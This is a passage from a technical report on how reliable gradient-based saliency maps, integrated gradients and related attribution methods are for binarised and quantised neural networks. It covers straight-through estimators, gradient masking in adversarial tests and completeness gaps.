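Their derivative is with respect to the first weight. But the output depends on that weight and the input only through their product, so swapping the two values produces the same reversal in the derivative with respect to the input. A saliency map would then show a feature as lowering the score when a slight increase in it would raise the score.

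The surrogate gradient does have a clear meaning in some special cases. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, studied a two-layer network with binary activations, a fixed second layer and first-layer weights that start at zero. If the network is wide enough and trains with the identity form on a hinge loss, which penalises wrong or weakly correct answers, each hidden neuron's weights remain a multiple of one shared vector u. The predicted class is then simply the sign of u · x. Training follows a subgradient, a generalised gradient for functions with corners, of the loss

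max(0, −y × (u · x))

where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. Ying stresses that this is a different loss from the network's own. For the input, the identity form gives a surrogate gradient of exactly u, which lists the weight of each feature in the decision. That map is informative even though the true gradient is zero. It works because the network has reduced to a linear classifier, and a deep BNN would be of little use if it did the same.

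### What the training theorems prove

Yin and colleagues asked why following such a gradient reduces the loss at all. In their two-layer network, the first weights w act on m patches of the input, and the second weights v combine the results of the binary step σ:

y = Σᵢ vᵢ σ(zᵢ · w)

Here zᵢ is a patch, and σ outputs 1 for positive values and 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes that the input entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that the correct labels come from a network of the same form with true weights v* and w*. It also assumes that the loss is the squared error averaged over infinitely many inputs, the weights are full-precision, w stays away from zero, and the learning rate is small enough.

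Under these conditions, training works with the slope of ReLU, which is 1 for every positive r, or of clipped ReLU, which is 1 only between 0 and 1. The average loss falls at every step, and the weights converge to a local minimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero. The proof compares two vectors: the average of the straight-through gradients over all inputs, and the true gradient of the average loss. For the ReLU slope, their inner product is

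sin θ × (v · v*)² / (2 × (2π)^(3/2) × ‖w‖)

where θ is the angle between w and w*. This is never negative, so the two vectors are never more than 90° apart, and in general a small step against the first also reduces the average loss. The identity form passes this check too, but its average gradient does not shrink to zero at certain local minima, so training cannot settle there.

*Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) replaced the infinite supply of inputs with a finite training set and also made the first-layer weights binary. If each patch has n entries, on the order of n² examples are enough for the average of the successive weight settings to converge to the right answer, while the individual settings need on the order of n⁴. The paper's experiments also showed that the method fails on general data that are not normally distributed, although normalising the data can make it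 work again. Photographs are not normally distributed, so the theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of image classification.

Even where the assumptions hold, these results do not justify a saliency map. They concern the gradient with respect to the weights, while a map uses the gradient with respect to the input. They also concern an average over many inputs, which can be correct even when the gradient for every input is wrong. For example, if the correct scores for two images are (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the surrogate gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), both averages are (1, 1), but each map highlights the wrong feature. Such errors can cancel in training, which takes many small steps on many examples, but not in a map, which comes from one backward pass on one image.

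The inner product is also a weak standard for an explanation. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an inner product of 8 and are only about 37° apart, which is close enough for training. As maps, however, one shows the second feature raising the score and the other shows it lowering the score. For a single image, the inner product can't distinguish between surrogates at all if every path from input to score passes through a binary step, because the true gradient is then zero and so is its inner product with any surrogate.

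The substitute slope has a better-founded interpretation for a single neuron. Gygax and Zenke show that it can equal the derivative of the neuron's average output under noise, but that derivative describes a noisy neuron, whereas the device runs a deterministic one.

### Estimators for weights and for activations

During training, a BNN uses straight-through estimators where it rounds the latent weights and where it rounds the activations. Only the activation estimators affect a saliency map, because the weights are constant after training.

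For weights, the choice of estimator matters little. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, compared two copies of a network, one trained with a custom slope and the other with the identity form. A latent weight affects the network only through the grid point to which it rounds, and the custom slope changes how quickly the weight crosses the interval around that point. With ordinary gradient descent, a suitable change to the learning rate and starting weights compensates for this, so the weights in both copies cross the boundaries at nearly the same time. In the simplest case, a slope of 0.5 everywhere is equivalent to the identity form with half the learning rate. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its own step sizes, no change is needed.

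The theorem for ordinary gradient descent requires the estimator's slope to be bounded, stay above some positive minimum and vary gradually. At each training step, the gap between corresponding latent weights then grows by at most the sum of two terms, one that depends on how far the two copies' gradients have already diverged and one proportional to the square of the learning rate. The clipped form and many other estimators in use don't meet the positive-minimum condition, but Schoenbauer and colleagues argue that the conclusion still holds for them.

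They tested this with 2-bit weights. In a small digit classifier, the two copies ended with 98.3% of their quantised weights matching, while changing the learning rate by 1% left 98.7% matching. In ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 68.9% and 75.6%, so the copies differed more, though their accuracies were within about 1 percentage point of each other. Kiemes found a similar pattern in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With binary weights and full-precision activations, mean accuracy ranged only from 89.95% to 90.35% across the eleven forms.

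None of this carries over to activations. Schoenbauer and colleagues exclude them from the theorem and remark that changes to activation estimators "cannot be equated to the STE". In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, the choice decided whether the network worked. They trained ResNet-20 on the same photographs with quantised activations and full-precision weights, and recorded these accuracies:

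| Activations | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| 4-bit | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

The identity form even damaged already good networks. When 4-bit networks trained with the other two forms were trained further with the identity form at a tiny learning rate, their loss rose significantly within 20 passes through the data.

The equivalence result therefore doesn't justify trusting a BNN's saliency map, because it covers only estimators that the map doesn't use. Anyone publishing such a map should state which activation estimator produced it. Recomputing the map with a second estimator is a simple way to check whether the pattern depends on that choice. An estimator that wrecks training probably does give poor gradient directions, but training well is not enough to make an estimator trustworthy for maps, since it shows only that the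 errors were tolerable on average.

### Why bit width matters

A substitute slope of 1 is a much better approximation with more bits, although the true gradient stays zero. If evenly spaced levels cover the range from −1 to 1, including both ends, an 8-bit grid has a step of 2/255, or about 0.0078. Rounding moves each value by at most half a step, so it alters the difference between two values by at most one step. For a change of 0.1, that is an error of at most about 8%. A 4-bit grid has a step of about 0.133, so rounding can erase a change of 0.1 completely.

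The table extends this original calculation to lower precision. The last column assumes that the starting value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 0.9.

| Activations | Step | A change of 0.1 becomes | Chance that it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.0078 | 0.094 or 0.102 | 0% |
| 4-bit | 0.133 | 0 or 0.133 | 25% |
| 2-bit | 0.667 | 0 or 0.667 | 84% |
| 1-bit | 2 | 0 or 2 | 95% |

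The average slope across the whole range is 1 at every bit width, because the rounded value always rises from −1 to 1, so the identity form is right on average even for a sign step. At 8 bits, changing the input by 0.1 also changes the output by about 0.1, but at 1 bit the output either stays the same or changes by 20 times as much as the input.

The cutoff in the clipped straight-through estimator is also easier to justify for multi-bit quantisers than for the sign function. A multi-bit quantiser clips values outside its range, so passing the gradient inside that range and blocking it outside matches how the quantiser responds to moderate changes in its input. The sign function has no such range. It maps 0.9 and 1.1 to the same output, but the clipped estimator passes the gradient at 0.9 and blocks it at 1.1.

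The 8% bound applies to one rounding step and to changes of about 0.1. Errors can build up over many layers, and 8-bit rounding erases a change of 0.001 about 87% of the time. Still, if the saliency map of an 8-bit network looks very different from the full-precision one, the substitute slope is less likely to be the cause than it would be in a BNN, and a change in the network itself is more likely.

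## How much information the gradients of binarised networks carry

If a gradient identifies what a network is sensitive to, moving the input a short way along it should change the output. Researchers have run this test many times using adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which a network misclassifies. The standard way to find one is to change every pixel slightly in the direction that, according to the gradient, makes the correct class less likely. If the gradient is informative, accuracy on the altered images falls sharply; otherwise the changes amount to noise, which networks mostly tolerate.

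A network may stay accurate under a gradient-based attack either because no small change to the input fools it or because such changes exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them, which is called gradient masking. One check is to attack without using the network's own gradient. If that works better, the high accuracy was due at least partly to gradient masking.

### Saturation and discontinuity

*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) compared BNNs with full-precision classifiers of handwritten digits. A single step using each network's own gradient, which changed pixels by up to 30% of their range, left the largest BNN with 78% accuracy and the largest full-precision network with 17%. Images built to fool a separate, smooth network reduced the BNN's accuracy to 39% but the full-precision network's only to 73%, so the BNN was much easier to fool than the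 attack using its own gradient had shown.

Galloway and colleagues suspected two causes, saturated outputs and discontinuity. Saturation arises in the last step of a classifier, where the softmax function turns the raw class scores, or logits, into probabilities:

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

When one logit is far above the rest, its probability is almost 1 and hardly changes, so the gradient of the probability is close to zero. A BNN's logits can be large because it adds up values of ±1, which are larger than typical full-precision weights and activations. In one of the BNNs, the logits were about four times as large as in the full-precision network. When Galloway and colleagues trained BNNs with a small learned scaling factor in the hidden layers, accuracy after the same one-step attack was 16%, close to the full-precision result.

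Defensive distillation, an earlier defence for full-precision networks, relied on the same effect. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restored the gradients, and their modified attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images.

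Discontinuity is harder to remove. Galloway and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With one hidden layer binarised, the derivative of the output had sharp edges and peaks, and its shape kept changing during training. Doubling the number of hidden units almost destroyed the derivative. They noted that a saliency map built from this derivative would highlight only two regions, with poor directional information, and that any further choice would be little better than a random guess.

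### Rescaling the logits

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, tested how much of the problem rescaling could fix in networks that were already trained. They multiplied all the logits z by one positive number β before the softmax, a technique called temperature scaling. This leaves the order of the logits unchanged, so the network predicts the same class. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the image x becomes

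∂L/∂x = β × (p(β) − y) × J

Here p(β) is the vector of probabilities after rescaling, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each row of the matrix J is the gradient of one class's logit. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, p(β) equals y and the product is zero, however informative J is.

A very small β would also shrink the gradient, because β multiplies J, so Gupta and Ajanthan tried two ways of choosing it. The first sets β so that J preserves a signal's size on average, then lowers β if the correct class would still have a probability above 0.99. The second tries 100 values for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to changes in the image.

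They then tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20-step attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 256 brightness levels. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 and of VGG-16, another standard image classifier.

| Network | No attack | Standard attack | Attack with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision ResNet-18 | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weight-binarised ResNet-18 | 93.18% | 26.98% | 0.00% |
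| Fully binarised ResNet-18 | 87.67% | 8.57% | 0.03–0.04% |
| Weight-binarised VGG-16 | 91.53% | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| Fully binarised VGG-16 | 89.69% | 78.01% | 0.01–0.02% |

Repeating the standard attack from 20 random starting points was much less effective than rescaling. It still left the weight-binarised ResNet-18 with 17.91% accuracy and the fully binarised VGG-16 with 59.26%.

The collapse of the fully binarised VGG-16 means that its surrogate gradient already held usable information before rescaling, because rescaling changes only how the loss gradient combines the rows of J. It leaves J itself, where the straight-through estimator acts, unchanged.

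The weight-binarised networks had the same problem even though their gradients don't need the STE, so the STE cannot be the only cause of masking. In the weight-binarised ResNet-18, some gradients were exactly zero. Gupta and Ajanthan replaced each gradient entry with its sign and measured the Euclidean length of the result, which is about 55 if all 3,072 entries are non-zero. The average over 500 images was 43.9, as if roughly one image in five had an all-zero gradient. For the fully binarised ResNet-18, the average was about 55.

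Softmax saturation may not explain everything either. Attacks that use differences between logits bypass the softmax, yet one of them reduced the accuracy of the weight-binarised ResNet-18 to 0% and that of the fully binarised one only to 4.57%. On VGG-16, a more elaborate version showed the opposite pattern, reducing accuracy to 8.23% for the weight-binarised network and 0.38% for the fully binarised one.

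However, Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in BNNs for ImageNet, and standard attacks on them succeeded completely. Those networks keep their first and last layers in full precision and have scaling factors in several layers. Most modern BNNs are built similarly, so blank or saturated gradients may be rarer in practice than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. The scaling factors may matter more than the first layer, since Galloway and colleagues' BNNs had masked gradients even with a full-precision first layer.

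### Why a successful attack is weak evidence for a map

A gradient can be good enough for a successful attack but still make a poor saliency map. Suppose a score depends equally on 100 pixels and the gradient has the wrong sign for 30 of them. A step along the gradient's signs still moves the score 40% as far as the best possible step, because the changes to 30 pixels cancel those to 30 of the other 70. A map made from the same gradient would show the wrong direction for almost a third of the pixels. An attack, like training, can also correct errors after each step, while a map has no later steps in which to do so.

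A one-step attack is closer to how a saliency map uses the gradient, and it was less effective against the fully binarised networks. With rescaling, one step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5–10% for full-precision networks, 3–6% for weight-binarised ones and 15–27% for fully binarised ones. So once saturation is corrected, the gradient of a weight-binarised network seems about as good as that of a full-precision one. The gradient of a fully binarised network still seems worse, as one would expect if the estimator adds errors of its own.

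### Logit maps and probability maps

For an explanation, the effect of rescaling depends on which output the map explains. If it explains a logit, rescaling does nothing useful:

∂(βz₁)/∂x = β × ∂z₁/∂x

Rescaling the gradient multiplies every score by the same constant, so the ranking of the pixels and the normalised saliency map do not change. The same holds for gradient × input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which all scale in proportion to the gradient. Rescaling also cannot restore a gradient that the estimator has set to zero, such as the sign neuron's gradient of (0, 0) under the clipped form.

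A map of a probability is different. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability is

∂p₁/∂x = p₁(1 − p₁) × ∂z₁/∂x − p₁p₂ × ∂z₂/∂x

In exact arithmetic 1 − p₁ equals p₂, so this is a multiple of the difference between the two logit maps. For the logits (20, 0), p₂ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and both coefficients have that size. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds p₁ to exactly 1, which makes the first coefficient 0 and leaves the second nonzero.

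The resulting map has nonzero scores, but they are wrong. Suppose the gradients of the first and second logits with respect to two pixels are (3, 1) and (1, 2). The correct probability map is proportional to (2, −1), so the first pixel supports the class and the second counts against it. The 32-bit map is proportional to (−1, −2), so both pixels appear to count against it. Normalising hides the problem because it scales scores of a few billionths up to ordinary brightness.

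With β = 0.1 the logits become (2, 0) and the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. Both coefficients are now about 0.0105, including the factor β, and the map is (0.021, −0.0105), which has the correct proportions. Scaling the logits by β also fixes a map of the loss, where p₁ − 1 would otherwise round to 0.

Larger gaps between logits make both terms zero, in ordinary networks too. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained full-precision networks to tell filled from empty bubbles on ballot papers. In one network, ResNet-20, the gradient of the loss was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles they tried, which they traced to 32-bit arithmetic. Of two visually similar images, the one with a logit gap of about 98 had a zero gradient, while the one with a gap of about 37 did not.

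With three or more classes, rescaling also changes what the map compares. The gradient of the first class's probability is

∂p₁/∂x = p₁ × Σⱼ pⱼ × (∂z₁/∂x − ∂zⱼ/∂x)

where j runs over the rival classes, so each rival counts in proportion to its probability. For the logits (20, 4, 0), the second class counts about 55 times as much as the third. After rescaling by 0.1 it counts only 1.5 times as much. The original map explains why the network chose the first class over the runner-up, while the rescaled one explains why it chose that class over both rivals almost equally. Anyone who publishes a rescaled probability map should therefore state β.

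A saliency map of a logit avoids the numerical problem, but a pixel can raise a logit and still make the class less likely. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel raises the first logit by 1 and the other by 2. A map of the difference between the two logits gives this pixel the correct sign and needs no rescaling.

### How much the surrogate gradient misses

Exact methods measure gradient quality more strictly because they establish whether a change that fools the network exists. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, translated BNNs into logical formulas and used a solver to determine, for each test image, whether any permitted change would alter the predicted class. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different substitute slopes and attacked each network using the slope it was trained with. The tuned slope is 1 − tanh²(αr), where r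 is the input to the sign step, and they chose α to make the attack as strong as possible.

| Slope | Accuracy, no attack | After gradient attack | True robust accuracy | Share of foolable images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% | 52% |
| tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% | 57% |
| Tuned tanh | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% | 69% |

The last column was calculated for this report from the other three. With the clipped form, the gradient led to a misclassification for only about half of the images where one was possible. Each row describes a different network, so the estimator may not account for the whole difference. But Jia and Rinard also report that the tanh form raised the attack's success rate on a smaller network from 19.82% to 23.25%. Saturation may also have contributed to the misses.

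In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) used integer programming to find the best possible attack on small BNNs, and gradient steps often fell far short of it. When they varied one input, the class scores of a small BNN diverged considerably from those of a copy with hard tanh in place of sign. However, Gupta and Ajanthan later found that a rescaled gradient attack fooled a small BNN more often than the faster search method that Khalil and colleagues had proposed. Part of the original shortfall was therefore probably due to the scale of the gradients.

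Spiking networks, whose neurons are also all-or-nothing, provide further evidence that the estimator matters. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) kept the forward pass fixed and changed only the substitute slope. It reports that this choice "hugely impacts" the success of attacks, although earlier work had found it unimportant for training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) notes that an attack using only the training slope can give a false sense of security, and tests several slopes instead.

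The problem largely disappears at 8 bits. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, studied two networks that infer imagined movements from electrical recordings of the brain. They compared input gradients before and after 8-bit quantisation by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, and found values of 0.998 and 0.996. Removing half of the weights had little effect on accuracy but lowered the similarity to 0.921 and 0.901. A gradient attack reduced the first network's accuracy to 22.83% at full precision and 22.57% at 8 bits, with no sign of masking. The 8-bit gradients came from simulations of the deployed networks, which ran mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. The simulated and deployed networks gave the same classification in 95–98% of cases.

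### Ranking parts of a network for pruning

Using gradients to decide which parts of a network to prune is a different test of the information they carry. Engineers often prune a full-precision network by removing its smallest weights, but this is impossible in a BNN because its weights are all the same size. In *Robust and Tiny Binary Neural Networks using Gradient-based Explainability Methods*, Sabih, Yayla and colleagues (2023) ranked the parts of BNNs by gradient-based scores and combined the ranking with a sensitivity analysis. They also used gradient-based explanations to guide training with deliberately flipped bits, which prepares a network for faulty memory. On audio and image tasks, their approach outperformed existing ones but lost a little accuracy.

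This suggests that surrogate gradients can help separate important parts of a BNN from unimportant ones. It is only indirect evidence for saliency maps, because a pruning score can average over many examples and an engineer can check it by removing the part and measuring accuracy.

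## Integrated gradients when the output moves in jumps

Integrated gradients can be checked without knowing the right explanation, because the scores should add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. When a network's output moves in jumps, the sum of the scores usually does not match that change.

### Where the completeness proof fails

Write φ(α) for the output at a fraction α of the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Sundararajan and colleagues derive completeness from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, write out the steps, which in simpler notation are

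Σᵢ IGᵢ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ dα = ∫₀¹ φ′(α) dα = φ(1) − φ(0)

The first equality is the definition, which requires the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point of the path. For the sign neuron, f(x) = sign(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), they are zero everywhere except at the halfway point, where they don't exist. The second equality is the chain rule, which holds because both sides are zero. The third equates the integral of φ's slope with its total change, which requires φ to have no jumps. Here φ jumps from −1 to +1 at the halfway point, so its slope integrates to 0 even though the output rises by 2.

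The requirement that the function be continuous everywhere is easy to miss because it is in a footnote. The proposition itself requires only that the function be "differentiable almost everywhere", which is true of the sign neuron. The footnote mentions that networks of sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators meet the continuity requirement. Sign or rounding steps in the activations violate it. Quantising only the weights leaves the output continuous, so completeness still holds at any number of bits.

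Continuity alone is not quite enough. The Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. The exact condition is absolute continuity, which ReLU networks meet. The integral can also fail to exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which runs along the function's kink, so the partial derivatives are undefined at every point on the path.

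Completeness holds if a smooth curve, tanh(k × r), where r is the weighted sum, replaces the sign step, but it fails for the step itself. On the path to (1, 1), the attributions are (1.21, 0.60) for k = 1 and (1.33, 0.66) for k = 2, and they approach (4/3, 2/3) as the curve steepens. For the step, they are (0, 0). ReLU networks differ in this respect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that as smooth curves get closer to the ReLUs they replace, the attributions converge to those of the ReLU network, provided that almost none of the path lies on a kink.

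A very steep curve is also hard to integrate numerically. With k = 100, the attributions should sum to 2. Fifty evenly spaced gradient evaluations give a sum of 6, because one of them lands exactly on the spike in the slope. Fifty-one evaluations straddle the spike and give 0.13.

### Surrogate gradients along the path

In practice, the software integrates a surrogate gradient. The table shows the result for the sign neuron at two inputs, with (0, 0) as the baseline. The output rises by 2 in both cases.

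| Gradient | Attributions at (1, 1) | Sum | Attributions at (0.6, 0.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Identity STE | (2, 1) | 3 | (1.2, 0.5) | 1.7 |
| Clipped STE | (4/3, 2/3) | 2 | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.2 |

On the path to (1, 1), the weighted sum rises from −1.5 to 1.5. The clipped form passes the gradient only while the sum is between −1 and 1, which is two thirds of the path, so the attributions are two thirds of (2, 1), or (4/3, 2/3). On the path to (0.6, 0.5), the sum rises from −1.5 to 0.2, so the gradient passes for 1.2 of the 1.7 increase.

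The clipped slope is the derivative of hard tanh, so these attributions are complete for hard tanh(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) and not for the neuron. Hard tanh rises from −1 to 1 on the first path and from −1 to 0.2 on the second. It matches the neuron's output at both ends of a path only if the weighted sums there lie outside the cutoff. These attributions therefore depend on the scale of the weights, as the plain clipped gradient does. Halving the weights and bias changes the attributions at (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), which sum to 1.5.

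Whether the attributions sum to the true change also depends on the step's output values. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses the clipped form with a step that outputs 0 or 1 instead of ±1. When such a neuron switches on, its output rises by 1, but the clipped slope still integrates to 2 across the whole cutoff, so the attributions sum to twice the true change.

In a deeper network, where the surrogate gradient generally belongs to no function, even the sum of the attributions depends on the path.

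### The completeness gap as a test

The completeness gap is the sum of the attributions minus the actual change in output:

gap = Σᵢ IGᵢ − (S(x) − S(x′))

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this as a routine check, which takes only two extra forward passes, one for the baseline and one for the input. They find that the usual number of steps is enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the right value, and advise using more steps if the error is larger.

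For a quantised network, using more steps removes only the sampling error. The clipped attributions at (1, 1) sum to 1.95 with 20 steps and approach 2 as steps are added, while the identity attributions sum to 3 with any number of steps. Recomputing the gap with twice as many steps is therefore a useful check. If the gap hardly changes, the gradient is not the network's own.

The outputs S(x) and S(x′) should come from the quantised network, ideally from the device itself. The comparison must also be made before the scores are normalised, because normalisation discards their total. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), for instance, uses a version of integrated gradients to select neurons in language models whose normalised score exceeds 0.8. Doubling every raw score would not change which neurons are selected.

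With the true gradient, the gap measures how much of the change in output happened in jumps. For example, the sign neuron with a weak shortcut, 0.1x₂ + sign(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), rises by 2.1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its true gradient gives attributions of (0, 0.1), so the gap is 0.1 − 2.1 = −2, because the gradient doesn't include the sign function's jump of 2.

With the identity form, the gap also depends on the number of bits. Across a single rounding operation with a range of −1 to 1, the surrogate total and the actual change differ by at most one grid step, which is 2 for a sign function but less than 0.01 at 8 bits. A large gap in an 8-bit network is therefore a reason to check for heavy clipping or a mismatch between the two copies of the network, unless errors have built up over many layers.

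A gap of zero does not prove that the map is right, because one total cannot check thousands of separate scores. Take the score

S = sign(3x₁ − 1.5) + sign(x₂ − 0.5)

The output rises by 4 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and each feature accounts for 2 of that. The identity form gives attributions of (3, 1), which make the first feature appear three times as important as the second. They still sum to 4, so the gap is zero, because an overestimate in one neuron cancels an underestimate in the other.

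Even with exact gradients, the attribution can depend on the path of integration. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that integrating along any path, not only the straight one, gives a complete attribution. For the product x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the straight path gives (0.5, 0.5), while raising x₁ first and x₂ second gives (0, 1). Both sum to 1, the change in the product.

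Maps computed over the whole path also appear to contain a good deal of noise in ordinary networks. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path at the point where the class score had made 90% of its rise. The rest of the path contributed only 10% of the sum, since positive and negative scores largely cancelled. But across three ImageNet classifiers, the attributions from this flatter part had, on average, 1.7 to 2.5 times the Euclidean length of those from the first part. The whole-path map was also more similar to the map from the flatter part (cosine similarity 0.85–0.88) than to the map from the first part (0.63–0.80). Maps from the first part alone were better at separating important pixels from unimportant ones.

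This problem is most extreme in a BNN without shortcuts. The output changes only at isolated points, so the surrogate attributions accumulate entirely where the output is flat. Miglani and colleagues advise plotting the output along the path, which for a BNN shows the location and size of the jumps.

### Giving credit for each jump

One way to handle the jumps is Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG), which Merrill and colleagues developed for lending models that combine decision trees with neural networks. GIG finds every point where the straight path crosses a boundary between two pieces of the function. It integrates the true gradient between crossings, then adds the size of each jump to the score of the variable that caused it.

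Suppose a tree outputs 0 if x₁ is below 0.4; otherwise, it outputs 1 if x₂ is below 0.7 and 3 if not. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises by 1 when x₁ reaches 0.4 and by 2 when x₂ reaches 0.7, so GIG attributes 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. If the path crosses several boundaries at once, GIG divides the jump among the variables using the Shapley value weights. Merrill and colleagues found that this typically happened at no more than a few crossings in a thousand.

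They tested GIG on a tree-based classifier of points in two interlocking crescents, with a third feature added to the data. GIG gave this feature none of the credit when it was pure noise and all of it when it copied the correct answer. Their other experiments used tree models, ordinary neural networks and combinations of the two, but no network with step activations.

Merrill and colleagues prove that GIG is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms, including that a variable that stays constant along the path gets no credit and that reversing the path reverses the sign of every score. But the proof covers only functions whose boundaries are each perpendicular to one input axis, such as decision trees, where each split compares one variable with one threshold. The sign neuron's boundary is the oblique line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and a neuron that takes an image patch as input has an oblique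 boundary in many dimensions. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not extend to such boundaries.

For these cases, the paper offers an informal rule of assigning credit along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The sign neuron's normal is (2, 1), so splitting the jump of 2 in that ratio gives (4/3, 2/3). Taken literally, the rule conflicts with the paper's own axioms, because it assigns 2/3 to x₂ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where x₂ never changes.

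The idea behind the rule works better. Merrill and colleagues approximate the step with ever steeper continuous functions that are constant along lines parallel to the boundary, and take the limit of their integrated gradients. Each feature's share is then proportional to its weight times the distance it moved:

creditᵢ = jump × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)

This gives attributions of (2, 0) for the path to (1, 0), (4/3, 2/3) for the path to (1, 1) and (1.41, 0.59) for the path to (0.6, 0.5). Each pair sums to 2.

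The result still depends on the choice of approximation, as the paper notes. A staircase of tiny steps, each perpendicular to an axis, can follow the sign neuron's boundary arbitrarily closely, and GIG's proof applies to it. But the path to (1, 1) crosses either a vertical face, which gives (2, 0), or a horizontal one, which gives (0, 2), and making the steps smaller does not determine which. Shifting the staircase at random gives an average of (4/3, 2/3), which supports the parallel approximation somewhat but does not prove it.

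The formula could apply to a BNN without shortcut connections, although this extension is an original derivation that still needs testing. If the first layer takes real-valued pixels and a sign step follows, the output can change only when a first-layer neuron flips. Each of these neurons has a sum that changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so the neuron flips at most once, at a point easy to calculate. One forward pass after each flip gives the size of the jump, and the formula divides that jump among the pixels.

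This has two drawbacks for images. A layer with 64 filters at 900 positions has 57,600 neurons, so it could require tens of thousands of forward passes, compared with at most a few hundred gradient evaluations for integrated gradients. Simultaneous flips would also be much more common than in lending data. A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, so with a black baseline, all of its neurons that see identical patches of plain background flip together.

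### Ratios of differences

DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with ratios of differences. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on the input and on a reference input, which plays the role of the baseline, and record how much each neuron's value differs between the two. For a weighted sum r, each input's contribution is its weight times its difference. For an activation function y = f(r), the "Rescale" rule uses the multiplier

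m = Δy / Δr

A single backward pass combines these multipliers in the same way as the chain rule combines derivatives.

For the sign neuron at (1, 1), the weighted sum differs from its reference value by 3 and the output by 2, so the multiplier is 2/3 and the attributions are (4/3, 2/3). At (0.6, 0.5), the multiplier is 2/1.7 and the attributions are (1.41, 0.59). Both results match the formula for an oblique jump, as they always do for a single neuron. Doubling or halving every number inside the neuron doesn't change the attributions, because the scale cancels.

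DeepLIFT can be seen as a straight-through estimator (STE) with a better-chosen slope. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that DeepLIFT equals ordinary backpropagation with each activation function's derivative replaced by its average slope between the reference and the input. A developer can implement it by overriding the same derivative that the STE overrides. The substitute slope varies by neuron and image, and it is zero for a sign neuron that has the same output for the reference and the input.

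Sign steps can produce excessively large contributions because their average slope has no upper limit, whereas a ReLU's is never above 1. Suppose one feature raises a neuron's sum by 3 and another lowers it by 2.9, taking it from −0.05 to 0.05. The output rises by 2, so the multiplier is 20 and the contributions are 60 and −58. These correctly sum to 2, but each is far larger than the change in output. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest using the gradient instead when a neuron's input is very close to its reference value. That works for a smooth function, but the gradient of a sign step that has just flipped is zero, so the jump isn't attributed to either feature.

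Their second rule, RevealCancel, handles this case better. It treats the positive and negative changes separately and averages the effect of each over the two possible orders. In the example, the positive change flips the neuron in either order and the negative change never does, so the positive change contributes 2 and the negative change contributes 0. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, RevealCancel was better than Rescale at identifying which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, but that network had no sign steps.

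### Several layers

With more than one layer of steps, GIG and DeepLIFT can disagree. This small network, constructed for illustration, outputs +1 only if both of its hidden neurons do:

h₁ = sign(x₁ − 0.3), h₂ = sign(x₂ − 0.6), output = sign(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5)

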